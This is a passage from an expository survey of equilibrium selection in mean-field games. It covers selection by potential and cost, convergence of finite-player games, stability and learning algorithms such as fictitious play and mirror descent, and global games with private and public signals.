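| Equilibrium final mean | 0.90 | −0.07 | −0.83 |
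|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | −0.238 | 0.006 | −0.111 |
| Average player's cost | −0.641 | 0.004 | −0.456 |
| Cost of a player who starts in +1 | −0.898 | 0.051 | −0.206 |
| Cost of a player who starts in −1 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.831 |

The equilibrium at 0.90 has both the lowest potential and the lowest average cost. One equilibrium likewise has both for every uneven start and every horizon with three equilibria. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the potential is lowest in the equilibrium where the initial majority grows, and that this equilibrium also has the largest |M|. Since the average cost is the potential minus M²/2, it must be lowest there too.

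A planner who could direct every player would do better than the best equilibrium. The planner minimises the switching cost minus M² over all possible final means M, not only those reached in equilibrium. In the example, the planner would bring 98% of the players to +1 at an average cost of −0.681, compared with 95% and −0.641 in the best equilibrium. Players in −1 switch too slowly in equilibrium because they ignore the benefit of their move to others. The planner's optimum is not an equilibrium of this game, so no selection rule can lead to it. Doubling the final rewards would make it an equilibrium, because the potential would then contain −M² instead of −M²/2.

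### Why the cheapest equilibrium depends on irrelevant terms

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom object that adding a function of the final mean to every player's cost never changes anyone's behaviour but can change which equilibrium has the lowest cost. No single player can affect the mean, so the extra term is the same whatever a player does.

For example, every player's final cost in the majority game could include an extra term M², perhaps because a lopsided population harms everybody. The players' best responses and the three equilibria stay the same, but the average costs become 0.165 at 0.90, 0.008 at −0.07 and 0.234 at −0.83. On average, the new term cancels the reward for matching the majority and leaves only the cost of switching, so the equilibrium with the least switching now has the lowest average cost. Adding 0.2·M instead gives the equilibrium at −0.83 the lowest average cost, −0.622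 against −0.461 at 0.90. A suitable function of M can make any of the three the lowest-cost equilibrium.

Such terms are common in economic models. For example, a government adds one when it funds a subsidy with an equal levy on everyone.

Adding the same term to the cost of every state doesn't change the potential, because the potential depends only on differences between the states' costs. Cecchin and Delarue build this into their definition, which requires the slopes of the potential to match each state's cost minus the average cost over all states.

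Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's example is the game on a line from the previous section, where every player starts at zero and wants to end near a target c that depends on the final mean. Of the three equilibria, staying at zero (c = 0) has the lowest cost. In the other two (c = 1 and c = −1), each player's cost is about 0.284 higher when T = 1. Yet the limit of vanishing common noise and the limit of many players both select these two equilibria, with probability ½ each.

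The ranking by cost depends on whether the final cost, ½(X − c)² = ½X² − cX + ½c², includes the term ½c², which the player can't affect. Without that term, the lopsided equilibria have the lowest cost, about 0.216 below that of staying at zero. Their potential is about 0.058 lower than at zero with or without the term. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom conclude that selection by lowest cost has limited scope.

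### The case for payoff dominance

The objection is only about how one player responds to a given forecast. But players also need some way to arrive at a forecast, and their costs may well matter there. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player is better off in it. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten argued in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) that rational players would not settle on a dominated equilibrium.

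Suppose everybody knows that equilibrium A is better than B for every player. A player who expects B must then believe that the others expect it too, even though they all prefer A. If the players can talk, they will agree on A, and they will keep the agreement because A is an equilibrium. On this view, the added M² should affect which equilibrium the players choose. If lopsided populations harm everyone, players who can talk have a reason to prefer a nearly even split.

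The argument is strong in the messaging-app game described earlier, which has equilibria where 30%, 50% and 70% of people adopt the app. Suppose an adopter gains the share of adopters minus their own threshold, and everybody else gets nothing. Nobody is worse off at 70% than at 30%, and all adopters are better off, so the average gain rises from 0.065 to 0.255. It is hard to see why people who could talk to each other would stay at 30%.

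Payoff dominance does not select a single equilibrium in the majority game, because players who start in +1 do best in the equilibrium at 0.90 and those who start in −1 do best in the one at −0.83. Only the equilibrium at −0.07 is dominated, and if M² is added to everyone's cost, none is. Ranking the equilibria by average cost resolves this conflict only if players choose an equilibrium before they know where they will start.

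A large population may also be unable to make the move. At 30% adoption, a person with a threshold of 45% loses 0.15 by adopting alone and gains only if more than 15% of the population switches together. In the game on a line, everyone starts in the same position and staying at zero is best for everyone. But with finitely many players, the average position moves slightly by chance, and each player can then gain a little by moving in the same direction. An agreement to stay at zero holds only if players ignore such small gains.

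### Why anyone would expect the lowest potential

The potential avoids the problem of irrelevant terms, but no player tries to minimise it. Graber gives a short proof that its minimisers are nevertheless equilibria. Suppose a population minimises the potential and some players use strategy j. Moving a small group of them to strategy i cannot lower the potential. The change in the potential is the size of the group times (the cost of i minus the cost of j), so i costs at least as much as j and no player using j gains by switching to i.

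This proves that the minimiser is an equilibrium, but not that a population will reach it. In the app game, the potential is the sum of the adopters' thresholds divided by the population size, minus half the square of the share of adopters. It is −0.020 at 30% adoption and −0.010 at both 50% and 70%. Minimising the potential therefore selects 30%, the worst of the three equilibria for the players. With a thousand people, the game has an exact potential and all three outcomes are exact Nash equilibria, but neither fact is a reason to select the minimiser.

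Selection also depends on what players can observe. If each player in the majority game sees only their own state, the players' final states are independent, and each player's expected final cost exactly equals its mean-field value. All three mean-field equilibria are therefore exact Nash equilibria for any number of players.

Cecchin and Delarue write that imposing the rule arbitrarily "would make little sense", and they justify it by adding common noise and letting that noise go to zero. They consider convergence of the finite-player games the most convincing justification. Cecchin and colleagues had already proved that, in the majority game where players see everyone's state, the finite-player games converge to the minimiser from any uneven start.

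### A theorem for games steered by the average position

Cecchin and Dianetti prove the same for a whole class of games. Their N players move in a space of any dimension according to

dXⁱ = (bXⁱ + αⁱ) dt + σ dWⁱ,

where αⁱ is the player's control, b is a fixed matrix and Wⁱ is individual noise. A player pays ½|αⁱ|² + ½|Xⁱ + ∇f(m)|² per unit of time and ½|Xⁱ + ∇g(m)|² at the end, where m is the average position of all N players. Each player thus follows a moving target that depends on the average. The functions f and g are smooth, and their gradients are bounded. Strategies are open-loop.

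The potential assigns a cost to each path of the mean that satisfies dm/dt = bm + β:

∫ (½|β|² + ½|m|² + f(m)) dt + ½|m(T)|² + g(m(T)).

The proof goes as follows:

1. **Average the players' conditions.** Write down the first-order condition for each player. Apart from the average position, everything in it is linear in the player's own state and control. When we average over the players, the individual positions disappear and we get equations for the average position alone.
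2. **Find a problem with the same conditions.** The averaged equations are also the first-order conditions of a single control problem, in which someone steers the average position under noise of strength σ/√N. The cost in this problem is the potential plus a correction of order 1/N, which arises because each player makes up 1/N of the average.
3. **Use the noise.** With σ > 0, the averaged equations have exactly one solution. The control problem has a minimiser, which must satisfy these equations, and so must the average position in the Nash equilibrium. The two are therefore the same.
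4. **Let N grow.** For each N, the equilibrium average costs no more in the control problem than any other plan. The correction and the noise vanish in the limit, so every limit of the equilibrium averages costs no more than any other path. It therefore minimises the potential.

Step 3 does the selecting. Without noise, the first-order conditions can have several solutions, including some that don't minimise anything.

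To see the theorem at work, let players on a line move for one unit of time, with a final cost of ½(X − 4·tanh(m))² and no running cost except ½α². The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the target lies between −4 and 4 on the same side as the average. If the average starting position is 0.5, there are three equilibria:

| Final average position | 2.20 | −0.26 | −1.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
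| Potential | −2.21 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| Average player's cost, up to a common constant | 2.90 | 0.58 | 4.37 |

By the theorem, the average position in the N-player equilibrium approaches the path that ends at 2.20. The equilibrium at −0.26 has the lowest cost for the players, but the finite games never approach it.

The limit is a single path whenever the potential has only one minimiser. Let v(m₀) be the lowest potential that the population can reach from the starting mean m₀. The minimiser is unique exactly where v is differentiable. Since v is locally Lipschitz, it is differentiable at almost every m₀, so the minimiser is unique for almost every starting mean.

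In the example, the exception is m₀ = 0, where the paths to either side tie. Flipping the sign of every player's noise and starting position flips the average path, so if the starting positions are symmetrically distributed, the population is equally likely to go left or right. By the same argument with rotations, every direction was equally likely in the earlier example in several dimensions. Ties can still occur in a game without such a symmetry, and Cecchin and Dianetti's theorem then shows that the limit lies among the minimisers but doesn't give the probability of each one.

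### The conjecture for other potential games

Cecchin and Dianetti conjecture that finite games lead to minimisers in all potential mean-field games. This cannot extend to one-shot games without noise, because in the app game local minimisers remain equilibria for any number of players. In the known cases, noise leaves the finite game with a single equilibrium.

A direct proof would be easy to attempt if the N-player game had a potential of its own, but it usually doesn't. An exact potential requires that player j's position affects player i's marginal cost exactly as much as player i's position affects player j's. In one dimension, with Cecchin and Dianetti's final cost, the two effects differ by

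g‴(m) · (xᵢ − xⱼ)/N².

This mismatch is zero for g(m) = m² but not for most other functions. It shrinks quickly as N grows and disappears in the mean-field game. With closed-loop strategies, a player who deviates also changes what the others do, which affects their switching costs, so even the majority game's potential no longer matches the deviator's cost. Mathematicians know more about games in which N players cooperate to minimise a common cost, but Cecchin and Dianetti point out that such games are in general not close to those in which the players act separately.

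Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, study games that have only an approximate potential. A function of the players' strategies is an α-potential if, whenever one player changes strategy, the change in the function differs from the change in that player's cost by at most α. At a minimiser, no player can lower the function by changing strategy, so none can lower their own cost by more than α. A minimiser is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium with error α.

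Guo and colleagues construct these functions for players with individual and common noise, and prove that the error vanishes as N grows if and only if the limiting mean-field game is a potential game. The minimisers then converge, at least along subsequences, to mean-field equilibria. Their theorem allows much more general costs than Cecchin and Dianetti's, but it applies only to the equilibria found by minimising the α-potential. It doesn't cover the limits of other Nash equilibria that the players might play, so the conjecture remains open.

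### Games without a potential

With three or more states, many games have no potential. Suppose players in state 1 want to move to state 2, those in 2 want to move to 3, and those in 3 want to move back to 1, and that this stays true while the population moves once round the cycle. Every move lowers the cost of the player who makes it, so a potential would have to fall at each step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. The rule of lowest potential therefore doesn't apply. Guo and colleagues' functions still exist, but their minimisers may approach only approximate mean-field equilibria, with an error that doesn't shrink as N grows.

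For games without a potential, most results on which equilibria the finite games approach cover cases where a single number describes the equilibrium, as in the bank-run game. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom expect selection to be much harder in higher dimensions. The average cost is defined in all these games, but the objection about irrelevant terms applies to all of them.

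## Selection by stability and by learning

Ranking equilibria by cost or potential assumes that everybody forecasts the population path exactly. Real forecasts are always slightly wrong, so another way to choose among equilibria is to check whether people's responses shrink or enlarge a small forecasting error. An equilibrium may last if the responses shrink the error, but if they enlarge it, the population can stay there only by reaching the equilibrium exactly and never making an error afterwards.

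### Repeating the best response

An equilibrium is stable under the best-response map Φ if applying Φ repeatedly, starting from any path close enough to the equilibrium path, gives paths that converge to it.

When one number describes the equilibrium, stability requires the slope of the map to lie between −1 and 1. When the equilibrium is a whole path, the slope is replaced by a set of eigenvalues, the factors by which the map multiplies particular patterns of error. *Coupled-Improvement Policy Iteration in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) explains that repeated responses converge from every nearby starting point if all the eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, and that the equilibrium is unstable if any has absolute value above 1.

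The follow-the-crowd game, in which players incur a penalty at every moment they are in the minority, allows an exact calculation. With no background switching (η = 0) and a population that starts evenly split, the path on which nobody moves is an equilibrium. Now suppose people expect a small lean m(t) instead.

1. While everything is small, the advantage of being in +1 obeys dz/dt = −m with z(T) = 0, so z(t) is the total lean still to come.
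2. Players respond to z, and the lean that they actually produce, call it n(t), obeys dn/dt = z with n(0) = 0.
3. The actual lean therefore satisfies n″ = −m, with n = 0 at the start and n′ = 0 at the end.

If the expected lean is sin(kt) and kT is an odd multiple of π/2, the actual lean is the same curve multiplied by 1/k². The factors are therefore (2T/π)², (2T/3π)², (2T/5π)² and so on.

For T = 1 the largest factor is 0.41, and every small lean dies out. For T = 2 it is 1.62, and a lean grows with each response. Stability ends at T = π/2, where the largest factor is 1. The first extra equilibria also appear there, because a factor of 1 means that a small lean reproduces itself. For T = 10 the factors are 40.5, 4.5, 1.6 and 0.8, and the three above 1 match the three pairs of extra equilibria at that horizon.

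With background switching, Hajek and Livesay conjecture that the largest factor exceeds 1 exactly when the horizon T is longer than the critical horizon T_c, and their numerical check for η up to 0.499 agrees. The conjecture is true because the largest factor rises continuously with T and can equal 1 only if the linearised equations have a nonzero solution, which first happens at T_c.

### A conjecture about finite games

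Hajek and Livesay also conjecture that the limits of the N-player equilibria are exactly the mean-field equilibria that are stable under the best-response map. To test this, they solved the game with 400 players numerically and simulated it starting with 200 players in each state. For η below ½ and a long enough horizon, the population drifted to one side and stayed there, and for larger η it stayed evenly split. (One passage of the paper mistakenly swaps the two cases.) The simulated populations never followed the mean-field equilibria that swing from side to side.

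They then tested the swinging equilibria. With T = 20, they slightly changed a path that crosses the even split once and applied the best-response map 10,000 times. In both runs the paths ended at an equilibrium that never crosses the even split. In other runs, some equilibria that they expected to be unstable seemed to attract paths from a very small neighbourhood, but so did some paths that are not equilibria. They concluded that their numerical method might be producing false fixed points.

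The conjecture fails in both directions if it is taken as a rule for all the two-state games in their paper. In the majority game with 60% starting in +1 and T = 2, the best-response map has a slope of about 0.25 at the equilibrium that ends at −0.83, so it is stable, but the finite games approach only the one that ends at 0.90. In the minority game with an even start and T = 2, the slope at the only equilibrium is −4, so it is unstable, but the finite games still approach it.

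In the solved games that reward imitation, every known limit of the finite games is stable. It may therefore be reasonable to reject an unstable equilibrium of such a game, but stability isn't enough to select one.

### Two other meanings of stability

Yin and co-authors, who proposed the game of oscillators, call a steady state of a game that never ends stable if an equilibrium path leads back to it after the population is moved slightly away. In the follow-the-crowd game, small deviations from the even split change at the rates ±√(4η² − 1). If η is above ½, one rate is negative and the population can return to the even split. If η is below ½, the rates are imaginary, so it can't return, and the two lopsided steady states are stable instead.

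This test disturbs where people are and assumes that they forecast correctly afterwards, whereas the best-response test disturbs their forecasts. The two tests can give different results. In Hajek and Livesay's avoid-the-crowd game, which penalizes players for having company, the even split is stable in the long-run sense for every η. But when η = 0, the best-response map multiplies the broadest deviation from the even split by −(2T/π)², so the even split is unstable under repeated best responses for every horizon T above π/2.

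*A mean-field game model for homogeneous flocking* (2018) follows the approach of Yin and co-authors, with a test that lies between these two. The test traces a change in the population through the players' values and back to the population, and a steady state passes if the change comes back smaller. *Phase Transitions in Turnpike Theory For Mean-Field Games* (2026) studies a class of potential games and finds that the same threshold determines when new steady states appear and how quickly long games settle near the old one.

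Briani and Cardaliaguet (2016), in *Stable solutions in potential mean field game systems*, call an equilibrium stable if the linearised equations have no solution except zero, or equivalently if none of the factors equals 1. Such an equilibrium is isolated, meaning that no other equilibrium from the same start lies close to it. They also prove that if a path minimises the potential from time 0, the rest of the path from any later time is stable and is the only minimiser from that time. If there were a second minimiser, a population could follow the first path up to that time and then the second. The combined path would have the same minimal potential, so it would be an equilibrium, but equilibria in their games never change direction abruptly.

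In the majority game, for example, the tie between the two mirror-image paths from an even start exists only at time 0.

Their condition is weak, however. The middle equilibrium of the majority game, at −0.07, has a slope of 3.3 and meets it.

### Learning from past rounds

Now suppose that a population plays the same game every day and always starts from the same distribution. If everybody expects today what happened yesterday, the forecasts follow the best-response map. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, players have a longer memory and respond to the average of all past rounds. After round n + 1 the forecast is

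(n · old forecast + newest path) / (n + 1).

Averaging stops the overshooting that keeps repeated responses from settling in the minority game. With an even start and T = 2, a first guess of 0.1 leads to forecasts of −0.31, 0.15, −0.04, 0.005 and 0.000. In general, if the best-response map multiplies an error by λ, fictitious play multiplies it by 1 + (λ − 1)/(n + 1) in each round. The error therefore dies out if λ is below 1, however negative, and grows if λ is above 1.

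Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, introduced fictitious play to mean-field games and proved that it converges in potential games, in the sense that every limit point is an equilibrium. For monotone games, Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, proved a convergence rate for the continuous-time version. Exploitability, the most that one player could gain by deviating from the population's current behavior, falls in proportion to 1/t, even with common noise.

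In a potential game, if an equilibrium is a strict local minimum of the potential, all its factors are below 1, and if the potential falls in some direction from the equilibrium, one of them is above 1. Fictitious play therefore tends towards a local minimum, but which one depends on the first guess. In the majority game with 60% starting in +1 and T = 2, a first guess of −0.06 leads to forecasts of −0.04, −0.01, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.17, converging to 0.90. A first guess of −0.08 leads to −0.11, −0.15 and −0.19, converging to −0.83.

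This example conflicts with a theorem of Briani and Cardaliaguet, which states that fictitious play in a potential game converges to any equilibrium that is stable in their sense if the first guess is close enough. The equilibrium at −0.07 is stable in their sense, but forecasts that start near it on either side move away. In their game, players diffuse in a periodic space, and the same thing happens there if the players start evenly spread and attract one another strongly enough. The proof fixes a round after which forecasts and responses stay close together, and only then chooses the first guess. But that round depends on the first guess, and it comes later and later as the guess approaches an equilibrium that the forecasts move away from. The theorem's conclusion does hold at strict local minima of the potential, where all the factors are below 1.

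The tests give these verdicts on four equilibria, all with T = 2:

| Equilibrium | Slope | Repeated responses return | Fictitious play returns | Isolated | Limit of finite games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority game, 60% start, 0.90 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority game, 60% start, −0.07 | 3.3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Majority game, 60% start, −0.83 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
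| Minority game, even start, 0 | −4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two later works extend the theory for potential games. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games with Optimal Stopping* (2023) treats players who choose when to stop, and proves that limit points satisfying a regularity condition are local minimisers of the potential. Meynard (2026), in *Learning controls in mean field games*, lets players average the others' actions instead of their distribution. If everybody moved right in the first round and left in the second, averaging the distributions would give a forecast with half the population on each side, while averaging the actions would give one in which nobody moves. Meynard proves that averaging actions converges to the set of equilibria without monotonicity, even with common noise, if the costs are convex in each player's own position and action.

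Meynard also considers a single agent who directs the whole population and lowers the potential step by step, using only local information. This agent too ends at an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one with the lowest potential. In the majority game, an agent who starts from a plan to reach −0.5 would stop at −0.83.

### Online mirror descent

In online mirror descent, each player keeps a score for every action in every state and at every time, instead of an average of past populations. After each round, the player adds to each score the value that the action would have had against that round's population, and then chooses actions with higher scores more often, for example with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

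*Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (2017) proves that online mirror descent converges to the unique equilibrium when players move without noise and the costs are monotone and convex. In *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021), Perolat, Perrin and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version converges under monotonicity, including in games with common noise or several populations. In their experiments, the method was much faster than fictitious play and solved games with hundreds of billions of states.

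Without monotonicity, the outcome of mirror descent also depends on its starting point. Suppose people choose between two messaging apps, and when a share p uses app A, its users receive 2p and the users of app B receive 1 − p. The score of A then rises relative to that of B whenever p is above one third. If 34% of people start on A, everybody ends up on A and receives 2. If only 30% start there, everybody ends up on B and receives 1, although A has both the lower potential and the higher payoff.

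### When learning never settles

If a game has neither monotonicity nor a potential, learning may not converge. Suppose players in a plane start around zero and move for one unit of time. Moving at speed v costs v²/2 per unit of time, and the final cost is half the squared distance from a target. The target lies at a distance of 4·tanh|M| from zero, in the direction 45° to the left of the population's final mean M. The best response is to end halfway between the start and the target, so the only equilibrium is M = 0. But under fictitious play the forecast spirals outward to a circle of radius 1.16 and keeps circling. Each new round counts for less in the forecast, so the total number of rounds played grows 535-fold with each full turn.

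Delarue and Vasileiadis (2021), in *Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games*, solve this with common noise. Their games have linear motion and quadratic costs, and the population's mean shifts the target, as in the example above. Such a game has only one equilibrium under common noise of strength ε, but they could not prove that ordinary fictitious play finds it, so they changed the algorithm.

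In these games, a player's best speed has the form −k·X − h, where X is the player's position, k does not depend on the crowd, and h depends on the forecast. In each round, the algorithm adds to the common noise a drift that cancels the h of the previous round, then reweights the noise scenarios to correct for that drift. As h settles, the simulated mean hardly depends on the players' responses, which removes the feedback that kept the forecasts cycling. Delarue and Vasileiadis prove that the forecasts then converge without assuming monotonicity or a potential.

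They also apply the method to games without common noise, by adding the same random disturbance to every player's action. This is exploration in the sense of reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions that it does not yet think best. After n rounds with p time steps each, the result is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error of order

ε + (1/ε)·(1/n + 1/√p),

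apart from logarithmic factors. A weaker disturbance is closer to the original game but harder to learn with. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds and sixteen times as many time steps.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the method approaches as ε shrinks. In a numerical example with several equilibria, the method found the one that the theory of vanishing common noise predicts. Ordinary fictitious play also converged, but sometimes to a different equilibrium. The method needs a disturbance that all players share, because independent experiments by the players would average out. Such a disturbance is easy to add in a simulation but harder to arrange among real people.

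### Searching for every equilibrium

An analyst who wants to know all the equilibria should not use a method that avoids some of them. Guo, Hu and Zhang turn the search into an optimisation problem in *MF-OMO* (2022), for games with finitely many states, actions and time steps. The unknowns are a population path, a value for each state and time, and a loss for each action, which is how much worse that action is than the best one. The objective adds up the violations of three requirements:

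- the path follows from the players' actions;
- the values and losses are consistent with the rewards along that path;
- players use only actions with a loss of zero.

The total is zero exactly at an equilibrium, even if the game isn't monotone, has no potential or has several equilibria. Gradient descent on this total reaches an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. When there are finitely many equilibria, it can therefore reach each of them from a suitable starting point. When rewards are linear in the population and the transitions don't depend on it, solving a finite number of linear programs also gives an equilibrium. There can be as many as 2⁴⁴ of these programs, or about 18 trillion, for two states, two actions and eleven time steps.

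Newton's method solves the linearised equations at each step. Berry, Ley and Silva (2024), in *Approximation and perturbations of stable solutions to a stationary mean field game*, prove for a class of stationary games that it converges to any equilibrium where the linearised equations have only one solution, if it starts close enough. In the majority game, Newton's method starting from −0.1 gives −0.063 and then −0.067, which is the middle equilibrium to three decimals. Repeated best responses from the same starting point end at −0.83.

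These methods give every equilibrium the same score of zero, including those that no population could stay near. They therefore don't select among equilibria, and aren't intended to. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) presents the optimisation approach alongside fictitious play and mirror descent, and treats computing several equilibria as a separate application.

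Recent work on reinforcement learning mostly studies games with one equilibrium. *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (2025) uses deep neural networks for populations that change over time. Its discussion of convergence assumes a unique equilibrium and suggests the Lasry-Lions condition as a way to ensure it. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) also tests its algorithm where its convergence condition fails. The algorithm oscillated indefinitely when the only equilibrium was unstable, and when there were several stable equilibria it either converged to one of them or oscillated.

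### Do people learn like this?

These results are most plausible as predictions when people actually repeat the game. Commuters, for example, choose a departure time every working day, see the traffic and adjust. Repeated responses, fictitious play and small steps towards the best response all move away from the equilibrium at −0.07, so the prediction that commuters will leave it doesn't depend on which of these rules they follow.

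Whether the players end at 0.90 or −0.83 depends on their first forecast. The programmer chooses that forecast in a simulation, but in a population it comes from history, and how long people remember determines how long the effect of history lasts. Suppose the majority game has ended at 0.90 for 100 rounds, and then an outside event forces everybody to end each round at −1. Players who average all past rounds keep a forecast that leads back to 0.90 until the event has lasted 104 rounds. Players who give the latest round a weight of 10% lose that forecast after 7 rounds, and players who remember only the last round lose it after one.

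*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) designs a learning rule for finite games to exploit this dependence. Players test their beliefs about one another and sometimes experiment. They spend most of their time near equilibria, and the way they experiment determines which ones. Researchers could in principle use data to estimate how players experiment, but they usually choose the step sizes in a mean-field algorithm to make the program converge quickly.

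Learning also takes time that some populations don't have. Depositors in a bank run and the first users of a new app have no earlier rounds to average, so they have to base their forecasts on what they know or hear about one another before they act.

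## Selection by private signals and payoff shocks in economic models

Economic models of bank runs, currency crises and investment booms can also have several equilibria, and many of them have a continuum of players. In most of the games so far, players know the costs exactly and are unsure only about the other players. Economists' best-known response to this problem is the global game, in which each player also observes the payoffs with a small private error, and this can be enough to leave a single equilibrium.

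### The investment game

Suppose a continuum of people each decide once whether to invest. Investing pays θ + l − 1, where l is the share of people who invest and θ measures the strength of the economy. Not investing pays 0. If θ is above 1, investing is profitable even if nobody else invests, and if θ is below 0, it loses money even if everybody invests. If θ is between 0 and 1 and everybody knows it, everybody investing and nobody investing are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, a share 1 − θ invests and everybody is indifferent, but this is unstable because a slightly larger share would make investing attractive to all.

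Now suppose nobody sees θ. Each person has a private signal x, equal to θ plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, and no other information about θ. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, analysed games of this kind with two players, and Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work out the version with a continuum. A person with signal x expects θ to be x, and expects anybody else's signal to be x plus an error with standard deviation √2·σ. If the others invest whenever their signals exceed a cutoff k, the expected payoff from investing is

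x − Φ((k − x)/(√2·σ)),

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. The second term is the share of people expected to stay out.

The argument then discards strategies round by round. Take σ = 0.1.

1. A person with a signal below 0 expects to lose money by investing even if everybody else invests, so that person stays out. By the same reasoning, a person with a signal above 1 invests.
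2. Everybody can work this out. The most investment anyone can now expect is that all people with signals above 0 invest. But a person whose signal is exactly 0 expects half the others to have lower signals, and so expects a loss of ½. Even in this best case, investing pays only for signals above 0.148, so everybody below 0.148 stays out.
3. Repeating the step with 0.148 in place of 0 raises the bound to 0.245, then 0.314, then 0.363. From the other side, the signal above which everybody invests falls from 1 to 0.852, 0.755 and 0.686.
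4. The bounds can stop only at a cutoff k where a person with signal k is indifferent when all the others use k too. That person expects half the others to invest, so k − ½ = 0.

Both bounds therefore meet at ½, and the only strategy that survives is to invest if the signal is above ½. This holds for every positive σ, but at σ = 0 there are several equilibria. When σ is 0.1, about 84% of people invest if θ is 0.6, and about 16% invest if θ is 0.4.

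It is hard to believe that people reason this far. After step 1, it takes 13 more rounds to bring the lower bound within 0.01 of ½ when σ is 0.1, and more than a hundred when σ is 0.01. Morris and Shin reply that a simple rule leads to the same choice. Each person uses their signal x as the estimate of θ, treats every value of l between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. Investing then pays x + ½ − 1 on average, so the person invests if x is above ½. The belief about l is correct for a person exactly at the cutoff. A signal does not reveal whether it is higher or lower than other people's, so the share of the population with a higher signal is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

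The argument works only if players think θ could take a value at which one choice is best whatever the others do. If everybody knew that θ lay between 0.2 and 0.8, they would rule out such values, so step 1 would discard nothing and both stable equilibria would survive.

### Risk dominance

With two players, investing pays θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 if not, and the cutoff is again ½. Harsanyi and Selten call an action risk-dominant in such a game if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, so investing is risk-dominant when θ is above ½. Van Damme and Carlsson show that, in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant action as the noise in their signals vanishes.

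The selected outcome can be inefficient. If θ is 0.4, everybody would earn 0.4 if all invested, but with precise signals almost nobody does. Payoff dominance would select the equilibrium in which everybody invests, whereas minimising the potential gives the same result as the private signals. When a share L invests, the potential is (1 − θ)L − L²/2, which is 0 if nobody invests and ½ − θ if everybody does, so minimising it also selects investing exactly when θ is above ½. In any game with two actions and identical players, the payoff advantage averaged over a uniform l equals the drop in the potential from nobody to everybody.

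Risk dominance also doesn't depend on payments that a player can't influence. Morris and Shin give each of two players a small extra payment δ whenever the other invests, and the cutoff stays at ½. The payment does matter if the players can talk first. When δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both report their signals truthfully and reach the efficient outcome. When δ is positive, a player who intends to stay out still wants the other to invest, so talking can't be relied on to produce truthful reports or the efficient outcome. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack*, Szkup and Trevino (2015) found that more precise signals moved people towards the efficient outcome and away from the risk-dominant one.

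Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that with more players and actions, vanishing noise still leaves one strategy profile in games where players gain by moving in the same direction, but which one may depend on the shape of the noise. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) reports a theorem by Veiel for two players with many actions and signals in several dimensions, which shows that uniqueness fails if the game contains a certain kind of cycle of profitable moves, like the one that ruled out a potential in the earlier three-state game.

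### When people share information

The uniqueness result relies on people being unsure what others believe. Suppose they also see a public signal y, such as an official forecast, and that θ is normally distributed around y with standard deviation τ. Each person combines y with a private signal into one estimate of θ. According to Morris and Shin, a cutoff κ for this estimate gives an equilibrium if

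κ = Φ(√γ·(κ − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴)·(σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

This equation also has the form "result = guess". The slope of the right side is at most √(γ/2π), so each y gives exactly one cutoff if γ ≤ 2π. If γ > 2π, some values of y give three cutoffs. When γ is this large, people with similar estimates know that most others' estimates lie close to y, and they can coordinate on y much as they could on a known θ.

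Uniqueness therefore requires private signals to be far more precise than public ones. For τ = 0.1, σ must be below about 0.034, and for τ = 0.01, below about 0.00035. Christian Hellwig made a related analysis of a currency-attack model.

Even a unique equilibrium can depend heavily on the public signal. If τ and σ shrink to zero with σ = 2τ², the public signal has no effect on anybody's estimate of θ in the limit. Yet if y is ⅓, the cutoff approaches 0.70 instead of ½, because each person expects the others to have slightly worse news and knows that they expect the same. As in the tax game with uneven common noise, the outcome in the limit of small noise depends on how the two kinds of noise shrink relative to each other.

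Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), raise a more damaging objection, which is that public information often comes from the players themselves. In their model, people decide whether to attack a currency peg, which falls if the share of attackers exceeds θ. With private precision α_x = 1/σ_x² and public precision α_z = 1/σ_z², the equilibrium is unique exactly when

α_z/√α_x ≤ √(2π),

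or equivalently σ_x ≤ 2.5·σ_z², to one decimal place. Now suppose that people first trade an asset that pays θ. People with better private signals trade more aggressively on them, so the price conveys more. The noise in the price is σ_p = ρ·s·σ_x², where ρ is the traders' risk aversion and s is the size of the random changes in the supply of the asset.

Halving σ_x therefore cuts σ_p to a quarter and the limit 2.5·σ_p² to a sixteenth. With ρ = s = 1, there are several equilibria whenever σ_x is below about 0.74. More precise private signals therefore restore multiplicity, the opposite of their effect when the public signal is fixed. As σ_x goes to zero, the peg can either hold or fall for every θ between 0 and 1, as it can when everybody knows θ. Angeletos and Werning get similar results when there is no market and people see a noisy measure of how many others are attacking, as depositors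 do when news of a run spreads.

The result depends on the price becoming precise fast enough. If the asset's payoff is only loosely tied to θ, some noise remains in the price however precise the private signals are, and the equilibrium is again unique as σ_x goes to zero. But if the payoff depends on the size of the attack, multiple equilibria survive despite this noise. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* raises the same objection about market prices.

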